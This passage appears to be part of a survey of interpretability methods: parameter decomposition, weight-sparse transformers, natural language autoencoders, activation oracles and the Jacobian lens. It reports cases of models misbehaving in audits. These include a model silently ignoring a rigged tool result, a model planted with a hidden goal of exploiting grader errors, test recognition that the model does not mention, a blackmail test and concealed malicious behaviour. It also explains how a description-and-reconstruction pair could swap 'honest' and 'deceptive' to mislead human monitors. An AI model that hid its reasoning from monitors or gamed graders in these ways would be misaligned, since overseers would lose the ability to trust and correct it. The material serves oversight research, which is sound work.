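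Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and hardly affected the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. The intervention is precise, but a decomposition based on two sentences explains very little of the model. With so few examples, unused components can also learn a new way to produce the answer, and they had to add a special loss to discourage this.

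*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model, a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It decomposed the roughly 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. The method could use up to 38,912 rank-one components but used only about 10,000 in total, with an average of 205 for each word or word piece.

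Bushnaq and colleagues' main innovation was a harder test of which components matter. A helper network gives each component an importance between 0 and 1 for every word. If the importance is 0, researchers should be able to weaken the component by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant ones, without changing the output. Suppose component A adds 1 to the score of a word and component B subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary ablation would suggest that neither matters, even though removing only one changes the score. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train against an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most harmful way to weaken the unimportant components.

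To make the losses easier to interpret, they also reported how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant components removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The components that supposedly matter therefore do only as well as the original model did after 12 per cent of its training. SAEs have done no better on this measure. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10 per cent, for an SAE with 16 million entries that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

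A stronger adversary also breaks the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they doubt that full robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never coincide in practice. The same problem weakens compact proofs.

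Circuits found with the adversary differed greatly from those found without it. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.59 to "her". Ordinary pruning reduced the explanation to six components, which raised that probability to 0.90. They formed two sensible pathways, one carrying the information that the princess is female and one responding to the verb. But when the adversary partly restored other components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand the adversary had 150 components and kept the probability at 0.44.

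This casts doubt on many earlier circuits. Six components can produce the right answer by themselves, but the full model also has to suppress pathways that favour other words, and the small circuit omits that suppression. When the researchers ran the small circuit for "The prince lost" on the sentence about the princess, it predicted "his", which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default.

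The method has also helped with attention, where SAEs and transcoders have struggled. In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that make the model attend to recent words. The pair works across several attention heads, and removing its contribution eliminated most of this attention in all of them. Researchers who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism in each.

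To test practical usefulness, the team edited one component by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in unrelated text. This is weak evidence of usefulness, because the researchers chose a task for which the decomposition contained suitable components. The result resembles the record of SAEs, which also tend to do worse than simpler methods when people have enough labelled data.

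### Scaling by going back to activations

The researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* online, calling their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". An independent test five months later, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), had discouraging results. The paper decomposed one matrix from each of three models. A language model was then given four passages that activated one component and one passage that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

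| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, so people who know it better might get better results from it. They did try a more favourable way of deciding when its components were active, but this barely improved its results on the larger models.

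The method of Cao and colleagues ties each component to a feature of the activations, which it learns at the same time, much as an SAE would. Each component is active only when its feature is. The method trains components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues judge components by the output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and found components for several known steps in its circuit for sentences about one person giving something to another. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern they were supposed to produce.

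But this method does not require the components to add up to the original weights, or the unimportant ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested such requirements and found that they had mixed or harmful effects. These requirements were supposed to fix the faults of SAEs, so much of the original argument for decomposing weights does not apply to the version that works on the largest models.

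### What happens to features and their anomalies

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argues that parameter decomposition solves the problem of defining a feature. Researchers would first identify a network's mechanisms, then define a feature as any property of the input that activates one. This treats computations as more basic than representations. The definition excludes "cat or car", unless the network has a mechanism that handles cats and cars together. It also allows for properties that people don't yet understand, and it doesn't refer to what some larger network would do.

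The definition is clearer than the earlier ones, but it depends on the criteria for a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a component is, so two researchers who measured simplicity differently could find different mechanisms, and therefore different features.

The strongest practical argument for the approach is that it discourages feature splitting. Suppose we split the part of the toy matrix that contains the 2 into one copy for English text and another for French, and added a part with −2 to keep the total right. Training would rule out this arrangement because, on English text, an adversary could switch on the French copy as well, giving 4 instead of 2.

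Bushnaq and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the method between half and four times its usual number of components. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time, while transcoders used roughly as many entries as they were given. This is progress by Lakatos's standard, because the theory behind the method implied the result and the older methods gave no reason to expect it. The record on the other anomalies is less complete.

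| Anomaly of SAEs | Why it should disappear | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Extra copies would interfere with one another | Supported in small models |
| Absorption | Components must add up to the original weights | No direct test by Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Features with several dimensions | A mechanism can have several dimensions | Researchers must group rank-one components afterwards, and have hardly tuned the grouping |
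| Geometry of features | Features lie where mechanisms need to read them | An argument without a decisive experiment |
| Features spread over heads or layers | A mechanism can include weights from anywhere | Good for attention heads; limited for layers |

Sharkey also argues that if the components add up to the whole network, no mechanism can be missing, and at worst some components will be more complicated than necessary. One reader replied that this could leave a large component that nobody can explain, which would be little better than a missing feature. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition includes a remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The remainder is small, since leaving it out raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but it plays the same role as the error of an SAE.

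Another reader asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms each need the full strength of the same weight. If that weight is 2, two separate components would need a total of 4, so the rule that prevents false copies would force both mechanisms into one component. Nobody knows how often real networks share weights this way.

### Whether this is the old approach applied to weights

A third reader suspected that parameter decomposition was the old approach with weights in place of activations. The reader copied Sharkey's description of the new approach, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and found that it still made sense. Researchers who use SAEs also care about mechanisms, and they intervene on features to check that the network uses them. Sharkey replied that the new approach was bound to resemble the old one because he and his colleagues had designed it to solve the old one's anomalies.

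Both approaches look for a long list of directions, only a few of which matter at a time, and both rely on language models to judge whether the results make sense. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be treated as a special case of parameter decomposition. The important difference is that parameter decomposition is required to account for a fixed set of weights. This leaves it less room to invent components than an SAE, which can always add entries to its dictionary. The difference matters only in versions that keep the requirement.

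Both approaches also assume that any one input needs only part of the network. One commenter on the 2026 announcement worried that the most important circuits, such as those a deceptive model would use to avoid being caught, might be active on most words. The method penalises components for being active often, so it might divide such a circuit badly. It can represent mechanisms that are almost always active, since the components for attending to recent words were important on 97 and 99.8 per cent of words. But that mechanism is simple, so the result may not carry over to a plan to deceive someone.

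It is hard to say which approach gives shorter explanations because they count different things, which is a mild form of incommensurability. A transcoder entry may write to several layers, while a rank-one component belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues responded by comparing the methods under three ways of counting, and their own did better each time. However, they had trained their method to match the model's final output, but the transcoders to match the activations in each layer. When they gave all the methods the same objective, the advantage disappeared, although their method still performed better on objectives it had not been trained on.

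A switch to parameter decomposition would currently involve a substantial Kuhn loss. Researchers have used sparse dictionaries to study how a commercial model plans a rhyme, and SAEs helped teams uncover a hidden goal, whereas decompositions of weights have explained pronouns, brackets and parts of known circuits in small models. Better scaling might make up for this loss, but another could be permanent, because parameter decomposition ignores information that has no effect on the output. This is an advantage when studying how a model reached its answer, but a disadvantage when trying to find out what else it knows.

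### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to keep networks from becoming tangled during training, instead of untangling them afterwards. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

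The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A pruning algorithm learned which neurons and channels to keep, and held the others at their average values over the training text. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the circuits from the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on that circuit's task.

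The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

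| Text | Opening brackets | Symbols | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| List within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, and the complete sparse model made them. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The correct predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the researchers had not used those errors to find it.

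The examples are favourable, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. Some neurons still have several functions, especially in harder tasks. The pruning test holds everything outside the circuit at fixed values, and the six-component circuit for "her" shows how much a test with only one kind of ablation can miss. The comparison between sparse and dense models is still informative because the same test was used on both, but the true circuits may be larger in both.

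Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of parameters, setting more to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the computing requirements as unsolved.

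Follow-up work has tried to reduce the performance lost to sparsity and to make explanations less dependent on chosen tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a design by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output stage and loses less predictive ability than a fully sparse model. The paper examines whether people can explain single weights without first choosing a behaviour to study. This would address a weakness of the 2025 work, whose circuits for 20 selected tasks reveal little about what else a model can do.

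### Explaining a network built to be explained

Gao and colleagues changed the standard of success as well as the method. Earlier programmes tried to explain how an already trained network works. Under the new standard, researchers may choose a network that is easier to understand, as long as it can do the task. This is reasonable for an organisation that needs a small model for a narrow, high-stakes job, because it will use the network it examines. But an explanation of a different network is useful to someone who has to judge an existing commercial model only if the two networks work alike.

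Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models can serve as model organisms, as fruit flies do in genetics. The sparse and dense models make the same error on long lists, which supports this hope, but two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. Using the sparse circuit to predict the effect of a change inside the dense model would provide stronger evidence.

They took a step in this direction with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge's encoder and decoder form a kind of SAE whose entries are the sparse model's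 activations, so bridges could bring back some of the earlier problems with SAEs. A successful change also shows only that the dense model has usable information about quotation marks, and the model may not process this information with the same nine connections.

Since sparse copies of whole frontier models are infeasible, Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal. Before relying on one, researchers would need to check that changes with no effect on the sparse model also have no effect on the original. Without this check, they could miss a pathway for deception that exists in the original but not in the sparse model.

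## Judging replacements that describe activations in words

Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training are meant to show how a network computes its outputs. Three other possible replacements for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe in words what a network represents at a given moment. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a list of words. The results are easy to read, but fluent text can be convincing even when it is false.

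### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from these passages. The text plays the same role as the list of active entries in an SAE.

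Untrained copies write nonsense, because they have never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a model would be thinking about there. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Suppose three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.25, an average of 0.32. Training then makes the description with an error of 0.25 more likely and the one with 0.40 less likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reduce its errors on whatever the verbaliser writes. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

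FVE = 1 − average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning.

This objective does not reward truth or readability. The descriptions stay readable because the verbaliser is first trained to imitate Claude's prose and is then penalised for moving far from that style. In early runs without the imitation stage, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the FVE rose.

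### What improves with training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether the descriptions also became more informative. Scores rose with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score on one set of classification questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would do well on all five tests, so researchers can use them to compare autoencoders but not to show that an autoencoder is needed.

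The researchers also checked whether the two models were using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Longer training can make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Every test score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since reconstruction is a proxy for how useful the descriptions are.

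Their tests also suggest that descriptions can contain information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers. Qwen3-8B identified a blogger's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, under almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B just by reading the text, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the descriptions.

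### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. This is strong support for the descriptions, because they led to a prediction about the training data that could easily have been wrong.

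In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's.

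Researchers can also test a description by editing it. They run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. For the couplet about a rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed other words to match. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it wrote a rhyme from the edited description.

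A stricter version used a prompt that rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers more common, and randomly changing the activation had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did more than promote a word it contained. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

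In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest that the added difference in this experiment may work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activation can influence the choice, but not that it contained a belief about rewards.

The same problem affects the audit's evidence about whether the model recognised tests. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each reply and counted the reply as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of replies met this standard. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4 per cent (2 of 50). The share of replies counted as aware rose when researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and tended to fall when they made prompts more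 realistic.

These checks show that the measure responds to the difference between tests and real use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, it would give the same result if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial. To distinguish this from recognising a test, researchers could remove the representation and see whether the model behaves worse, as Anthropic did with a steering vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates are also poor estimates of how often a model recognises a test. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of replies with 50 descriptions would contain at least one.

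### Finding a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the auditing game in which a model secretly exploits errors in its automated graders, this time with an AI agent as the auditor. The model's training data included invented research papers about these errors, and the agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned of them as a documented phenomenon. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, and the autoencoder also helped agents with full access. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the part of the data that contained the invented papers, they did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder added nothing.

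This is a better result than SAEs achieved, with two reservations. First, the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought earlier rules undervalued. This change favours tools that provide such evidence. Second, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had the same knowledge of the invented papers, and its descriptions might partly reflect its own memory instead of the activation. Researchers could check this by giving the same verbaliser activations from a version of the model that never saw the papers.

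### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers can check claims about a text against the text itself. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named things and 24 per cent about details, according to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

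Error rates are higher for the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three invented names. When the researchers trained three autoencoders themselves, errors and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

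A false claim about a text could still be a true claim about the activation, since a model can represent the text incorrectly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the normal way and started another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
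|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Both autoencoders describe the same model, so the difference in plausibility comes from how their training began, not from what the model represents. Training removed useless text. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared within 100 steps. But a false sentence can survive if it helps the reconstructor. Much of the useful information seems to be in the last passage, which describes the latest word, because an autoencoder trained on that passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

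Bazzani and Mossing reduced errors by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a brief final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method works only for claims that someone can check, which usually excludes claims about a model's hidden reasoning.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but a reconstructor that must name a single direction still has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description, so the verbaliser is not rewarded for that information. In their variant, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so ruling out directions reduces the error. This limited the growth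 of errors and kept much of the gain in useful information.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are questions about which words come just before or after the activation. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, the oracle learns from examples with known answers.

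The main tests used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On secret instructions written in code, it scored 59 per cent against 52. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model.

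*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might score well by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some older tests, activation descriptions gave no information beyond what a model could get from the input. Karvonen and colleagues therefore taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly named attributes such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent without oracle training. When asked directly, the models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly. The oracles had learned to read some of this information from the activations, but missed most of it.

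Oracles also give confident answers that are only guesses. The question gives an oracle a cue for a plausible answer, whereas an autoencoder gets no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their oracles' scores by 10 per cent. They also doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model had inferred that an English-speaking user was Russian.

### The Jacobian lens

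The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens and does not need a second model to write prose. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's last step, which scores possible next words. The logit lens gives poor results when middle layers represent concepts differently from the last layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, corrects for the difference with an averaged table of derivatives, *J*. The table shows how small changes in a middle activation *h* affect the last layer, at the same word and at later ones, on average across many positions in 1,000 prompts. The researchers then compute

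word scores = *W* · norm(*J h*)

where *W* is the model's own matrix for scoring words and norm is its usual rescaling step. The words with the highest scores form the list.

Suppose a model is working out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and its middle activation is (2, 0). In the last layer, the first number favours a comma and the second favours "spider". The logit lens therefore gives the comma a score of 2 and "spider" 0. Now suppose that raising the first middle number by 1 has these effects on the last layer:

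| | First number (comma) | Second number ("spider") |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Context B | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average | 0 | +1.0 |

Without the rescaling, the Jacobian lens gives the comma a score of 0 and "spider" a score of 2. Averaging removes context-dependent effects and keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model mention spiders.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could reveal malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. These interventions are better evidence than a convincing word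 list because they changed the model's behaviour.

Outside results are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.6-27B had to describe a match without naming the sport. The Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens showed punctuation fragments. But in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens may work better on larger, newer models, but two studies with different tests are not enough to establish that.

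The lens is also selective by design. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) concludes that it favours information that changes slowly and affects the output. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece, and the lists of words it produces are mostly unreadable in the first third of a model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, therefore distinguishes the space the lens finds from the space in which the model actually reasons.

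The October 2026 revision by Ayonrinde and Lindsey still uses one matrix per layer. It discards noisy groups of activations, filters out spurious words, and traces influence back through the layers using a different rule, taken from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. That rule produced fewer incoherent words in early layers, and ablating the directions it found had larger effects on the model. The ablation results are the more important evidence, because filtering can make a list of words look better without making it more accurate.

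### Whether identifying a state explains it

All three methods describe what an activation represents at one point. They do not show which components produced it or how the next layer will use it, so they fail the mechanists' standard of explanation. The Jacobian lens comes closest to meeting that standard, because its derivatives measure an average effect on later layers. Oracles and natural language autoencoders also use one opaque model to describe another, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which phrase.

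Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. For example, a description might read "active on words like 'sorry'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the part about "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the part about softening bad news is untested, and a false claim about the model's purpose could get the same score.

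Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will learn the right thing from the descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human who reads the descriptions believes the opposite of the truth.

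In his experiments, readers had to choose the true account of a conversation from a set of close but false alternatives. For one model, a language model that read the autoencoder's descriptions closed only 12 per cent of the gap between its score with shuffled evidence and a perfect score. For another, it closed about 25 per cent. With the transcript, it closed 92 to 100 per cent. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. Another test was about whether a hint had caused a model's answer, which could not be determined from the transcript. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

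Defenders can accept most of this criticism and still use the methods to generate hypotheses. How someone arrived at a hypothesis does not matter if an independent test confirms it, as with the malformed training data behind the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means. Descriptions may also include information stored in ways that linear tools such as probes and SAEs miss.

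Šekrst and Geld reply that independent tests are hardest to find where auditors most need them, such as when a model may have a secret goal that nobody planted. They are right about claims concerning a model's beliefs and motives, but a suspicious description can still help investigators decide where to look, and a false alarm only wastes their time. Clearing a model because its descriptions look innocent is much more dangerous, and auditors should not do it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an activation can contain a concept that an oracle fails to put into words. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model openly mentioned recognising the test more often than the autoencoder found signs of that recognition.

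### Tests that carry over and tests that need changing

Interventions on the original model adapt best to descriptions in words, and are made by editing the description. An edit should change the disputed claim without naming the expected result, as in the experiment on rewards for even numbers. Compact proofs have no obvious counterpart, because a description does not specify the intermediate steps that a proof would use.

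Controls need more adaptation, because a verbaliser could learn to describe the text even from an untrained network's activations. A better control is to give another language model the text without the activations. Researchers should also train the verbaliser from different starting summaries and trust the claims that recur across the runs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the verbaliser's own reconstructor with scores from an independent one, which can reveal a private code between the verbaliser and its reconstructor. An independent reconstructor still tests a description as a whole, so it cannot replace checks on individual claims.

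Tests of usefulness need no change for descriptions in words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, one model misread a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after investigators renamed them "a" and "b". Agents with a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or an SAE predicted such effects no better than agents with only the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had a real effect.

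The behaviours in this study arose naturally. Most auditing games use behaviours planted by narrow training, which may make those behaviours easier to read from activations. The agents also could not intervene on the model, so the study did not test editing or steering. Despite these limits, an auditor should try the transcript first, especially because describing activations takes so much text. An autoencoder produces about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.
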